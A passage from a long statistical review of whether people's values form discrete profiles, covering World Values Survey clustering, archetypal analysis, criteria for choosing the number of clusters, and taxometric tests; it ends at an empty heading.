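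This is good evidence that nationality and age leave much of the pattern in people's values unexplained, but weaker evidence for the classes themselves. The scoring formula, as written, averages over all the groups and does not use the new respondent's own country. The comparison therefore tests which grouping best reproduces the combinations of answers people give, not whether knowing someone's class is more useful than knowing their nationality. The formula also assumes, as mixture models usually do, that answers are unrelated within a group. That is implausible for a whole country, where people who like risk will tend to like novelty too. Latent class analysis has an advantage in this comparison because it chooses groups to make the assumption as nearly true as possible.

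The researchers also reduced the answers to yes or no and counted even "a little like me" as a yes, so 87% of all answers were positive. They did not correct for response style, and people in the largest of their five classes said yes to almost everything. At least part of what the model predicted was therefore elevation.

Standard latent class analysis predicted best with about 20 classes, not five, and then got worse as it began to fit quirks of the people it had been trained on. A Bayesian version, which accounts for uncertainty about which class each person belongs to, improved until about 30 classes and then levelled off. Some of the extra classes were tiny. In the Bayesian solution with 20 classes, the seven that tended to reject the self-transcendence portraits held a total of 3.6% of respondents. Albers and colleagues consider 20 classes enough to capture most of the structure, but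 find a smaller number easier to interpret. Schmidt and colleagues, an overlapping team, later chose eight. The same slow improvement could occur if values vary continuously, because a model made of separate classes needs many of them to approximate continuous variation.

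## World Values Survey evidence: cultural zones, subcultures and archetypes

The World Values Survey covers much more of the world than the European Social Survey and includes questions about religion, family life, trust and the role of government. Since 1981, its national teams have given a largely common questionnaire to new samples of people in each wave. They interviewed 94,728 people in 64 countries or territories between 2017 and 2022, according to *WorldValuesBench* (2024), which turns the answers into a test for language models. Researchers have found between two and eleven groups of people in the survey data, but the survey's best-known product is a map of countries.

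### The Inglehart–Welzel map

Political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew the cultural map from a factor analysis of ten indicators. On the vertical axis, countries range from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational ones. On the horizontal axis, they range from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. Each country is a single point at the average of its respondents' answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the two dimensions explain about 71% of the variance between societies, with correlations above 0.9 between successive survey waves. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes that independent studies have found similar dimensions.

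Both dimensions are continuous. The map's zones, such as Protestant Europe, Latin America and Confucian, are outlines around countries that share a religious or historical background. Merging two zones or splitting one would not move any country, so the number of zones is a choice about presentation.

The zones are also not value profiles of people. The 71% refers to differences between country averages, which can hide almost any pattern among individuals. Suppose everyone in one country scores 5 out of 10 on secular values, while in another country, half the people score 1 and half score 9. Both countries appear at the same point on the map, although the first contains one profile and the second two.

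Country averages can still be useful for studying societies. In *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture*, Schwartz treats culture as a value system that underlies a society's institutions and exists outside individuals, who need not share it. On this view, an average could describe a country's institutions well even if few of its citizens held average values. *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* likewise separates research on differences between societies from research on individuals, because the two have different aims.

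### How much people differ within countries

The World Values Survey asks which qualities are important for children to learn. In their countries' most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis included obedience. If we pool equal numbers from each country, the average variance within a country is 0.199, and the difference between the two averages adds another 0.024. Nationality therefore accounts for only 11% of the variance, and disagreement within each country accounts for the other 89%, even though the two countries differ a lot on this question.

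A single yes/no answer makes people within a country look more different than they are, because misunderstandings and passing moods also affect it. Over many questions, this noise partly cancels out, while small national differences add up. In *Endogenous Partitions*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) pooled respondents from the United States, China and Zimbabwe and used k-means to divide them into three clusters, without using nationality. One cluster contained 96.5% of the Chinese respondents, another 98.2% of the Zimbabweans, and the third 79.5% of the Americans. Most of the remaining Americans were in the Zimbabwean cluster.

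The same method separated East and West Germans less cleanly in 1997 data. One of the two clusters contained 76.7% of the East Germans, but over a third of the people in it lived in the West.

So most disagreement on a given question can lie within countries even if you can tell where someone lives from their answers to a long questionnaire. Clustering people from all over the world at once may therefore produce some groups that are little more than countries or regions.

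### Shared subcultures

Blaydes and Grimmer (2020), in *Political cultures*, use a mixture model that allows for both kinds of difference. They treat each country as a mixture of subcultures that exist across the world. In simplified form, the chance that someone in country c gives a set of answers x is

P(x | c) = Σₖ π_ck · P(x | k)

Here π_ck is the share of country c's people who belong to subculture k. The shares vary by country but the response patterns P(x | k) do not, so a Canadian and an Egyptian in the same subculture should answer alike.

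Blaydes and Grimmer mainly wanted to know how much people within each country agree on values, and found that this varies substantially between countries and regions. A simple measure of disagreement is the chance that two random residents belong to different subcultures. This would be 34% in a country where three subcultures have shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, and 67% in one where they have equal shares.

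The model assumes that the subcultures are the same everywhere, so it makes sense to count them across the whole world. This is a strong assumption. If devout Nigerians and devout Poles agree about God but disagree about the role of women, the model must either obscure that disagreement or add a subculture.

### Three archetypes

De Wit and Beugelsdijk (2024), in *Reconciling the individual and societal level in comparative cultural analysis*, combined the World Values Survey with its sister survey, the European Values Study. They found three archetypes among 137,505 people in 76 countries. An archetype is an extreme pattern of answers. Unlike a mixture model with K = 3, their method, archetypal analysis, describes each person as a blend of all three archetypes.

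Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis*, set out the standard procedure. After choosing the number of archetypes, K, the analyst runs an algorithm with these steps:

1. Pick K starting archetypes, for example K very different respondents.
2. For each person, find the blend of archetypes that comes closest to their answers. The weights in the blend cannot be negative and must add up to 1.
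3. Keep those weights fixed and move the archetypes to reduce the total squared error. Each archetype must itself be a weighted average of real respondents.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

In symbols, the method approximates person n's answers as

xₙ ≈ sₙ₁a₁ + sₙ₂a₂ + … + sₙₖaₖ

where a₁ to aₖ are the archetypes and the s terms are the person's weights. An invented example with two questions, each on a scale from 0 to 10, shows what a blend looks like.

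| | Importance of religion | Acceptance of divorce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Archetype A | 10 | 2 |
| Archetype B | 1 | 9 |
| Archetype C | 2 | 1 |
| Person who is 50% A, 30% B and 20% C | 5.7 | 3.9 |

A is this person's largest component, but the person is only moderately religious. Labelling them just "A" would overstate the importance they give to religion by 4.3 points.

With two or more archetypes, the best positions are on the outer edge of the data. A blend always lies between the archetypes that compose it, so archetypes placed further in could not reproduce the people beyond them. K-means centres lie inside the data, near typical members of each cluster, whereas few people, or none, may closely resemble an archetype.

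If people's answers filled a triangle evenly, three archetypes at the corners would reproduce every person's answers exactly, even though the population contained no separate groups. Finding three archetypes therefore doesn't mean that there are three kinds of people.

De Wit and Beugelsdijk describe each person as a configuration of archetypes. They also report that social and economic characteristics differ by archetype, and that the chance of finding a given archetype differs markedly between countries.

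*Whose Values Support European Institutions?*, a related analysis by Maseland, Beugelsdijk and van Herk, found three archetypes in data from 26 countries: a "post-modern liberal", a religious conservative and a leftist conservative. Every country had people resembling each archetype, and most Europeans leaned towards the two conservative ones. Differences between countries were small compared with those within them.

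Analysts have to choose the number of archetypes, K, just as they choose the number of clusters. *Subarchetypal Analysis* (2026) explains that they usually plot the error against K and pick the point where the curve flattens, or rely on expert judgement. *Biarchetype analysis* (2023) points out that the first three archetypes may change when a fourth is added, so a different K can reveal a different structure. A few unusual respondents can also shift an archetype towards their own answers, which matters in a survey where some people give the same answer to every question in a list.

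Changing the questions can change the number too. The marketing professor David Midgley describes another archetypal analysis of the World Values Survey in INSEAD Knowledge's *The Five Archetypes That Define National Culture*. His team used only the questions based on Schwartz's values, from 90,350 people in 60 countries, and settled on five archetypes: retreaters, social conservatives, social innovators, social hedonists and maximalists. (An earlier chapter, *Culture as a Configuration of Values* (2018), applied the same method to 52 countries.)

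The maximalists look like another case of the elevation problem. Midgley says they tend to avoid trade-offs between their values, so they may just rate most things highly. They predominate in the countries with the least diverse values, including Nigeria, Ghana, Pakistan, Qatar and Russia.

Midgley's team also assigned each respondent to the best-fitting archetype. Only 16 of the 60 countries had a majority for any one archetype, which again suggests wide variety within countries. But this method puts people who blend archetypes into a single group, so the national shares are sensitive to people who fit two or more almost equally well.

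### Two groups in each country

For their main analysis, Desmet and colleagues divided people into groups separately within each of 81 countries, rather than pooling the countries. They reduced an average of 193 questions per country to a few principal components, which are weighted combinations of questions chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. They then ran k-means 1,000 times from different starting points and kept the best result.

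They set the number of groups in advance, starting with two and then trying three, four and five. Their aim was to measure polarisation, which they define through "antagonism", the average squared distance between the values of two people who interact. If people mix only within their own group, antagonism falls by

r = (antagonism in the whole society − antagonism within groups) / antagonism in the whole society

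A high r means that people within a group are alike and the groups are far apart. With two principal components, two groups reduced antagonism by 41.5% on average. A third group reduced it by about 20 more percentage points, a fourth by about 9 and a fifth by about 6. Desmet and colleagues conclude that most of the decline comes from the first two or three groups.

Dividing a smooth distribution also reduces antagonism, so this does not mean that most countries contain two or three camps. Cutting a single bell curve in the middle removes 2/π of its variance, about 64%, and cutting an evenly spread population in half removes 75%. When Desmet and colleagues used only the first principal component, the average reduction was 68.5%, between those two figures. The reduction was smaller with two components, because a cut along one leaves most of the differences along the other.

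Thailand might be an exception. With two components, splitting respondents there into two groups reduced antagonism by 69%, more than is possible with any bell-shaped distribution, and adding more groups reduced it only slightly further. We would expect this from two real camps, but a flat distribution stretched along one dimension could also produce it.

Familiar social categories reduced antagonism far less than the clusters did. Grouping people by gender reduced it by an average of 1.3%, compared with 3.4% for ethnicity, 9.0% for party and 13.4% for religion. As in Albers and colleagues' comparison, the clusters had a built-in advantage, because k-means looks for the split that reduces antagonism most. Still, the low figures for gender and ethnicity show that these categories are poor guides to people's values overall.

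In the United States, the first split was mainly about religion, with 67.5% of respondents in the more religious group. When Desmet and colleagues allowed a third group, the religious majority divided by social capital, which covers trust, political participation and church attendance. The smaller secular group stayed largely intact even with four groups.

### Why the same survey gives different numbers

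*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) found more groups than any of these. It sorted 40,960 people in 24 countries into eleven profiles, using provisional data from the survey's eighth wave. Because the study was about attitudes to AI, it left those attitudes out when forming the profiles. It compressed 243 survey variables into ten numbers per person, then repeatedly merged groups of similar people.

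Flanders and Nungsari only compared solutions with 10 to 15 profiles, so they could not have found three or five. They included people's social position as well as their values. Changing the procedure's technical settings produced other sets of eleven profiles, whose agreement with the first set was between 0.43 and 0.68 on an index where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement. They do not treat the profiles as "fixed population kinds", which seems right given how many people changed groups.

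| Study | People | Number | What the number counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desmet and colleagues | 81 countries, one at a time | 2, then 3 to 5 | Groups within one country, with the number set in advance |
| de Wit and Beugelsdijk | 137,505 people in 76 countries | 3 | Extreme patterns that each person blends |
| Midgley, in INSEAD Knowledge | 90,350 people in 60 countries | 5 | Extreme patterns in answers to Schwartz's questions |
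| Flanders and Nungsari | 40,960 people in 24 countries | 11 | Clusters of people with similar values and social position |

These numbers could all describe the same population. In the earlier example of an evenly filled triangle, a researcher looking for dimensions would report two, while archetypal analysis would find three corners. K-means would divide the triangle into two groups or eleven, depending on how many the researcher requested, and a mixture model chosen for its predictions might need quite a few groups to cover the whole area.

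K archetypes can describe differences along at most K − 1 dimensions, so the triangle formed by de Wit and Beugelsdijk's three archetypes describes people along two dimensions, the same number as the Inglehart–Welzel map. The two pairs of dimensions may differ, because Inglehart and Welzel looked for differences between country averages rather than between individual people.

The studies also differ in how they treat differences between countries, which affects the count. The pooled analyses include these differences, which can justify extra groups, while Desmet and colleagues remove them by analyzing one country at a time. But dividing each of 81 countries in two gives 162 groups, and the method does not show which of them are versions of the same group.

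### Different understandings and changing values

Pooling also requires people in different countries to understand the questions and use the answer scales in similar ways. If people in one country avoid the ends of a ten-point scale, archetypal analysis will describe them as even blends of the archetypes, and a mixture model may put them in a separate subculture. Researchers could then mistake a difference in scale use for a difference in values.

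Flanders and Nungsari point out that the survey's shared codebook cannot establish that the national translations are equivalent. In their data, nobody in Morocco or Singapore is recorded as never having heard of AI, which may reflect how the question was translated or asked rather than universal familiarity. To stop the clusters from reflecting which questions each country asked, they kept only variables with at least 20 usable answers in every country. When they took 1,000 people from each country, the agreement with their original profiles was only about 0.43, so the profiles depend partly on how many people each country contributes.

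National averages have also moved apart over time. Across the 76 countries with at least two waves of data between 1981 and 2022, they diverged on 27 of the 40 values that every wave covered. The spread between countries more than doubled on whether homosexuality is justifiable and grew by 42% on obedience in children. In the first surveys of Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis chose obedience. In a sample with equal numbers from each country, nationality would explain about 0.5% of the variance in those answers, compared with 11% in the latest surveys.

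Disagreement within countries showed no such general trend. It rose in some and fell in others. A worldwide count of value profiles could therefore increase because countries have moved apart, even if no country has become more divided. Countries moved apart on the most divergent values mostly in the first five waves, so this should matter less when comparing recent waves.

In the United States, dividing people into two groups reduced antagonism by about 40% throughout the four decades that Desmet and colleagues studied, and the groups continued to differ mainly in religiosity and social capital. But the share of total antagonism explained by differences between Democratic and Republican voters rose from less than 5% before 2000 to around 15% in the last decade of the data, as each party's supporters came to resemble one of the two groups more closely.

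## How analysts choose the number of clusters, and why the criteria disagree

The researchers in the last two sections chose K in several ways. Desmet and colleagues fixed it in advance, Rudnev and colleagues stopped when a test showed no significant improvement, and Albers and colleagues looked for the number that best predicted new answers. These rules measure different things, so they can give different values of K for the same data. Schmidt and colleagues applied most of the common rules to the same 41,293 Europeans, and their results show where the disagreements come from.

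### Fit and penalties

The likelihood L is the probability that a fitted model gives to the observed answers. Adding a cluster never lowers the best achievable likelihood, because the new cluster can simply copy an old one. An analyst who looked only at fit would therefore keep adding clusters. Two popular criteria add a penalty for each of the model's p parameters, the numbers that the software has to estimate. For n people,

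AIC = 2p − 2 log L

BIC = p log n − 2 log L

Lower is better for both the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). In Schmidt and colleagues' standard model, each extra cluster adds 11 parameters, an average for each of the ten values plus the cluster's share of the population. These parameters add 22 points to the AIC and about 117 to the BIC. A cluster that lowered −2 log L by 60 would improve the AIC and worsen the BIC, so two analysts using different criteria could disagree about whether to include it without either making a mistake.

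The penalties differ because the criteria have different purposes. As Albers and colleagues explain, the BIC approximates the probability that a model is true, assuming the true model is among the candidates. The AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data. Albers and colleagues used held-out prediction, which measures this directly on respondents left out of the fitting. They tried only 5 clusters and multiples of 10 up to 70, so their best result for the standard model, about 20, could easily be several clusters too high or too low.

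Likelihood ratio tests compare K clusters with K − 1. Analysts calculate twice the gain in log L and ask how often a gain that large would occur by chance if K − 1 clusters were enough. The usual statistical tables don't apply, because a cluster with a share of zero could have any profile without affecting the fit. In the bootstrap test, the analyst fits K − 1 clusters, generates artificial datasets from that model, fits both K − 1 and K clusters to each one, and counts how often the artificial gain is as large as the real one. The Vuong–Lo–Mendell–Rubin test (VLMR) approximates the chance gains with a formula instead of simulating them, which is much faster.

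Many analysts rely on *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis* (Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén, 2007), a simulation study in which the BIC did best among the information criteria and the bootstrap test very consistently found the right number of clusters. But the study's samples contained 200, 500 or 1,000 people, and the European sample is over forty times larger than the largest of these. The bootstrap test also generates artificial groups with exactly the shape the model assumes. If real groups have a different shape, a significant result may mean that the model assumes the wrong shape, not that it has too few clusters.

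### Clear and well-separated clusters

Some measures ignore the likelihood and look at how cleanly the clusters divide people. Entropy, as analysts use the word here, measures how confidently the model assigns people to clusters:

entropy = 1 − (average of Hₙ) / log K, where Hₙ = −Σₖ pₙₖ log pₙₖ

Here pₙₖ is the chance that person n belongs to cluster k. A score of 1 means that every assignment is certain. In the invented two-group example near the start, the person with a 95% chance of belonging to group A contributes 0.71, and the person with a 34% chance contributes 0.08.

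Dividing by log K makes entropy a poor guide to the number of clusters. Someone with a 50% probability of belonging to each of two clusters contributes 0 when K = 2, 0.67 when K = 8 and 0.77 when K = 20, although the assignment is equally uncertain each time. *Latent classes of adolescent health behaviour, social covariates and mental wellbeing* reports entropy as a measure of classification accuracy but does not use it to choose K, which seems sensible.

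The Davies–Bouldin score compares how spread out clusters are with how far apart they are. In its usual form, the analyst adds the spreads of two clusters and divides by the distance between their centres. If each cluster has a spread of 1, the ratio is 0.5 when their centres are 4 apart and 1 when they are 2 apart. The final score averages each cluster's highest ratio with any other cluster, and lower is better.

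The silhouette score is calculated for each person, then averaged over everyone. If a is a person's average distance to the others in their cluster, and b is their average distance to people in the nearest other cluster, their silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

Neither score is defined for K = 1, so an analyst can't use either one to conclude that the population has no clusters. Suppose people are spread evenly along a single scale. Cutting the scale in half gives an average silhouette of 0.63, and cutting it into thirds gives 0.59. An analyst who maximised the silhouette would report two clusters even though the people are evenly spread.

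### How 41,293 Europeans became eight clusters

Schmidt and colleagues scored each respondent on Schwartz's ten values and fitted models with 3 to 20 clusters, using both standard and Bayesian latent profile analysis. The table shows how many clusters each criterion supports.

| Criterion | Number of clusters |
| --- | --- |
| AIC and BIC | 20 or more |
| Bootstrap test | 20 or more |
| VLMR, stopping at the first failure | 8 |
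| VLMR, continuing to the last significant gain | 16 |
| Entropy | Levels off at about 16 |
| Davies–Bouldin | 8 |
| Largest number before two profiles have nearly the same shape | 6 (standard) or 5 (Bayesian) |
| Relationship with demographics | Levels off at 5 |
| Relationship with attitudes | Levels off at 8 or 9 |

The BIC fell from 672,092 with three clusters to 523,640 with eight and 403,762 with twenty, so nearly half of the improvement came after the eighth cluster. Adding the twentieth cluster still improved the fit by about 5,800 points, roughly fifty times its penalty. The bootstrap test supported every added cluster, and the Bayesian model's criterion kept improving up to twenty.

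The case for eight clusters begins with the VLMR test, which first failed to find a significant improvement at nine (p = 0.628). But it found significant improvements again at 11, 12, 14, 15 and 16. The result at 11 deserves less weight because the row for ten clusters probably contains an error. Its AIC and BIC imply 130 parameters, which is the right number for eleven clusters. The ninth cluster also improved the fit by almost as much as the eighth (14,789 points compared with 16,607), yet the p-value jumped from 0.000 to 0.628. Stopping at the first failure therefore makes the choice of eight depend heavily on one erratic result.

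The Davies–Bouldin score gives more support to eight clusters. It was best at eight for both methods, and by a wide margin for the Bayesian one. For the standard method, 4, 5, 9 and 20 clusters scored nearly as well.

The researchers also checked how closely cluster membership was related to nine other variables. They used adjusted mutual information, which is 0 when two groupings agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they match perfectly. The score levelled out at five clusters for demographic variables and at eight or nine for attitudes and subjective opinions. This is a reasonable test of whether extra clusters are useful, but it tends to penalize large K because the measure's denominator can keep growing as analysts add clusters, even when the clusters contain no less information about the other variable.

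Finally, they asked whether the added clusters made sense. With three clusters, one was positive towards all ten values, one was negative towards all ten, and one was positive only towards the social-focus values. Moving to five added a personal-focus cluster and a growth cluster. Moving to seven split the social-focus cluster into strong and moderate versions and added a moderate personal-focus cluster alongside the stronger one. Moving to eight split the growth cluster into strong and moderate versions.

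So the eight clusters are three patterns at two strengths each, plus one cluster that is high on everything and one that is low on everything. The correlations fit this description, since the highest correlation between any two profiles rose from below 0.7 to above 0.9 at seven clusters in the standard method and at six in the Bayesian one. Two profiles with a correlation of 1 have the same shape and differ only in elevation or in how pronounced they are. If a value profile is a pattern of priorities, much of the increase from five to eight clusters comes from counting the same patterns twice.

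The high and low clusters appeared partly because the researchers did not remove response style. They report that centring the answers, or adding the method factor that produced the five European classes, led to fewer clusters. They consider it debatable whether analysts should remove response style, since it may be informative about people. That is fair, but analysts make this choice before applying any statistical criterion, and it changes how many clusters they find.

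Schmidt and colleagues define the optimal number of clusters as "both statistically justifiable and substantively meaningful". Eight fits that description and seems a good choice for predicting attitudes. Another analyst could defend five, because the shapes are still distinct at that number and more clusters add little information about demographics. An analyst who wanted to simulate realistic survey answers could defend twenty or more.

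### Why more data can mean more clusters

The BIC kept improving partly because the model assumes that, within each cluster, scores on each value follow a bell curve and, as is usual in mixture models, are unrelated to scores on the other values. Real groups are unlikely to fit these assumptions exactly, and the model can only account for the deviations by splitting the groups into more clusters.

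In the simulations by Guerra-Peña and colleagues, adding a second bell curve improved the BIC, even though the curve only accounted for the long tail of a single skewed group. Each further curve would correct some of the remaining error, but less than the one before. Say the second curve lowers −2 log L by 0.1 per person, the third by 0.01 and the fourth by 0.001. Each extra curve has three parameters (its centre, width and share), so the BIC adds a penalty of 3 log n for each curve.

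| People | Penalty per curve | Gain from second | Gain from third | Gain from fourth | K with the lowest BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 14 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 35 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 4 |

There is only one group in every row. The chosen K rises with the number of people because the gains from adding clusters grow in proportion to that number, while the penalty grows much more slowly. Critics have blamed skew for some reported personality clusters too.

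Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, proved a general version of this result. They studied Bayesian mixture models, which start with some probability on every possible K and update it as data arrive. Suppose the data come from a distribution that no finite number of the assumed curves can match exactly, although more and more curves can come as close as you like. Then, under mild conditions that bell curves satisfy, for every number k,

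P(K = k | data) → 0 as n → ∞

The model does not settle on a wrong number. It eventually abandons every number, including the true one, in favour of larger ones.

The proof has two steps. First, as data accumulate, the model puts nearly all its probability on distributions very close to the true one. Second, for each k, mixtures of at most k curves have a minimum error. If they could get arbitrarily close to the true distribution, it would have to be such a mixture itself, because a sequence of these mixtures can only approach another one or something degenerate, such as an infinitely thin spike. With enough data, the model therefore puts almost no probability on mixtures of at most k curves.

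The mismatch can be tiny. In one simulation, Cai and colleagues drew 99% of the data from two bell-shaped groups and 1% from a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails, and the estimated number of groups still grew with the sample size. They also analysed gene activity in about 3,000 mouse brain cells. The model found the known number of groups in a sample of 100 cells, but the number kept growing as they added cells. At any one large sample size, the estimate appeared quite certain, so an analyst with a single dataset would have had no warning.

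Setting an upper limit on K doesn't solve the problem. Cai and colleagues show that the probability then typically concentrates at the limit. Schmidt and colleagues' result seems similar, since their BIC was still improving at their limit of twenty.

The theorem is about Bayesian probabilities, but the BIC approximates these and behaves similarly. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) notes that the BIC finds the true K in large samples when the assumed cluster shape is exactly right, and tends to produce too many clusters when it isn't. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) points out that if the shape is wrong, there may be no true number of components. Held-out prediction doesn't prevent extra clusters either, because extra curves describe a skewed group better.

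### How much this matters in practice

Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components*, had already warned users of such models that in many applications the clusters are "purely notional" and asking for their true number is meaningless. In others there is a true number, as when an electrode picks up signals from several neurons, but nobody knows the shape of each neuron's signals. The estimated number can also depend on the analyst's initial assumption about where the clusters might lie. Allowing for a very wide range of positions makes the model favour fewer clusters. They suggest varying this assumption to see how much the result changes.

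They still think the estimates are useful for exploring complicated data, and one of their examples supports this. Their model found three clusters in the gene activity of 72 leukaemia patients, which matched three known types of the disease almost perfectly. Small samples can leave a lot of uncertainty, though. In a standard test dataset of the speeds of 82 galaxies, the two most probable numbers of groups were five and six, each with a probability of only 19%.

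Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, examined how much this inconsistency matters in samples of realistic size. They generated data from four groups, one of which was stretched diagonally because its two measurements were correlated. When the model allowed for correlation, it usually found four groups, even though one contained only 1% of the data. When it did not, their most reliable way of summarising the results usually gave seven clusters in samples of 10,000. In one example, four of the clusters together covered the diagonal group.

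They then analysed the mouse cells, which belong to seven known types. The most probable number of clusters was 8 with the more flexible model and 16 with the one that ignored correlations. Chaumeny and colleagues conjecture that models that assume the wrong cluster shape mostly split true clusters rather than mixing them, so the results stay fairly easy to interpret. An analyst who knows this could merge the pieces.

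This is partly reassuring, but the evidence is limited. The researchers tested only models that were too simple, not groups with an entirely different shape. Eight clusters is close to the seven known cell types, but the clusters matched those types poorly, with an agreement of at most 0.38 on an index where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance. The 16 clusters scored only slightly lower, at about 0.34. An analysis can therefore get the number nearly right without finding the right groups. The number of clusters also depended heavily on how the researchers condensed the flexible model's output into a single grouping, with different methods giving anything from 8 to 30.

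Merging also requires real clusters to merge back into, and it is uncertain whether human values have any.

Analysts also can't discard clusters just because they are small, since size alone doesn't distinguish a real minority from the tail of a larger group. *Nonnormality and a Small Latent Class in Growth Mixture Modeling* finds that the spurious classes produced by data that don't follow a bell curve tend to be very small, which suggests treating tiny clusters with suspicion. In Schmidt and colleagues' standard analysis, the smallest cluster contained at most 1% of respondents once there were 14 or more clusters. But Chaumeny and colleagues' smallest true group was also 1% of the data.

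Some statisticians aim to choose K with methods that tolerate clusters whose shapes don't exactly match the model's assumptions. The method in *Robustifying likelihoods* gives less weight to observations that fit badly, and it recovered the right number of clusters in an example where the ordinary criterion did not. *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures* (2024) instead allows each component to fit its group imperfectly, up to a limit, and proves that this finds the right number in large datasets under certain conditions. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) extends the idea beyond mixture models.

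These methods seem promising when real groups exist and the analyst roughly knows how irregular they are. For human values, nobody knows this. With a low tolerance, the analyst will still split skewed groups, and with a high one, neighbouring groups may merge. The analyst has to choose the tolerance instead of choosing K directly, and K depends on that choice.

### What a reported K tells the reader

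A reported K is the number of clusters that one rule, or a combination of several, selected for one dataset. It also depends on the cluster shape the analyst assumed and how they prepared the scores. If K is well below the largest number tried and hardly changes when the analyst uses half the sample, it is probably a stable summary of those data. But a stable K can still come from a population without K types, as the earlier example of adult heights showed.

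If K keeps rising as the sample grows, it mainly reflects how many people took part. Analysts can easily check this by refitting the model to random subsets of different sizes, such as 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 respondents. Readers who have only the published paper can check what range of K the researchers tried, whether the best value was at the edge of that range, and whether slightly more or fewer clusters would have changed the conclusions.

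*Digital-Use/Efficiency Phenotypes Versus Professional Role in Explaining Perceived Digital Benefit*, a study in anaesthesia and intensive care, is a good model for reporting the number of clusters when the criteria disagree. The BIC was best with two classes, while entropy and another version of the BIC kept improving up to four. The researchers chose three as a compromise, partly because the smallest of the four classes had only 14 people, and wrote that this did not identify "a uniquely true number of classes". They then repeated their main analysis with two classes and with four.

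## Tests of whether people fall into types or vary continuously

Stable clusters can appear even in a population without types, so researchers need a test whose result depends on whether types exist. Psychologists have applied such tests to more than a hundred traits, disorders and attitudes, but hardly ever to values. They have also debated whether answers from 1.5 million people reveal four personality types, and much of that debate applies to value profiles too.

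### Good clusters without types

Suppose people's preference for openness over conservation follows a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an analyst splits people into two groups at the mean. The upper group averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the lower group averages −0.80. If the analyst describes everyone by their group's average, the variance of those descriptions is 2/π, or about 0.64. Two groups therefore capture 64% of the variance, and more groups would capture more, even though the distribution has no gap at the cut and 38% of people are within half a standard deviation of it.

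| Number of groups | Variance captured |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 8 | 97% |

These figures hold if the analyst places the cuts to capture as much variance as possible, which k-means is designed to do. Eight groups describe the population almost perfectly even though it contains no types.

Dividing people into high and low on each trait doubles the number of groups with every trait added. Replication Index's *32 Personality Types* (2019) raises this objection to a claim that there are only three personality types. It argues that the three were really profiles, and that a person can resemble or be the opposite of each one, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. Extracting four factors instead of three would have given 16 "types", and five would have given 32.

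Looking for separate peaks in the data doesn't settle the question either, because it can miss real types. Two equally large groups with bell-shaped scores and the same spread produce a single peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. A test for types therefore has to use something other than the shape of one distribution.

### How taxometric analysis works

The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometric analysis to test his conjecture that people vulnerable to schizophrenia form a distinct group. The method compares how several measures of the same thing relate to each other in different parts of the population.

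Take an invented test for a "traditionalist" type, using measures of obedience, religious observance and attachment to custom. In a procedure called MAXCOV, the analyst sorts people by obedience, divides them into slices from low to high, and calculates the covariance between the other two measures within each slice. (Covariance is positive when people who score high on one measure tend to score high on the other.) If traditionalists are a real type, and the measures are unrelated among traditionalists and among everyone else, then

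covariance in a slice = p(1 − p) × D₁ × D₂

where p is the share of traditionalists in the slice, and D₁ and D₂ are the gaps between the two groups' averages on the two measures. With gaps of 2, the covariance is 0.04 in a slice with 1% traditionalists, 1.00 in a slice with 50%, and 0.04 again in a slice with 99%. A plot across the slices has a peak where the two groups mix. If people instead vary along a smooth dimension, the covariance is much the same in every slice and the plot is roughly flat.

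Other procedures test for a boundary in different ways. In MAMBAC, the analyst moves a cutoff along one measure and compares the average scores of people above and below it on another. The difference tends to be largest near the middle if there are two groups and at the ends if people vary continuously. In L-Mode, the analyst combines all the measures into one score and checks whether the distribution of scores has two peaks. Researchers trust a result more when several procedures agree.

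For many years they judged the plots by eye, which was risky. When the measures are lopsided, a smooth dimension can produce a curve that rises at one end, much as a small type would. In 2007 Ruscio, Ruscio and Meron introduced a better method, which Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, describe in their review of the field:

1. Simulate a dataset that resembles the real one but has an underlying dimension.
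2. Simulate another that resembles the real one but contains two groups.
3. Draw the same taxometric plot for all three datasets.
4. Measure how far the real curve is from each simulated curve.

The comparison curve fit index summarises the last step:

index = distance from dimensional curve / (distance from dimensional curve + distance from categorical curve)

If the real curve is 0.02 from the dimensional curve and 0.06 from the categorical one, the index is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.06) = 0.25. Values below 0.45 favour a dimension, values above 0.55 favour a type, and values in between are ambiguous. In one large simulation study, averaging the index over several procedures identified the true structure 99.4% of the time.

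The usual taxometric procedures look for one boundary between two groups, which limits their use for counting value profiles. They can test whether, say, Magun and Rudnev's Growth class is separate from everybody else, but they can't test a five-class typology all at once.

Combining two very different samples, such as hospital patients and students, can also create a "type" that exists only because nobody in between took part. Pooling survey respondents from China and Zimbabwe could have the same effect, so a taxometric test of values would be more convincing within a single country.

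### What taxometric studies have found

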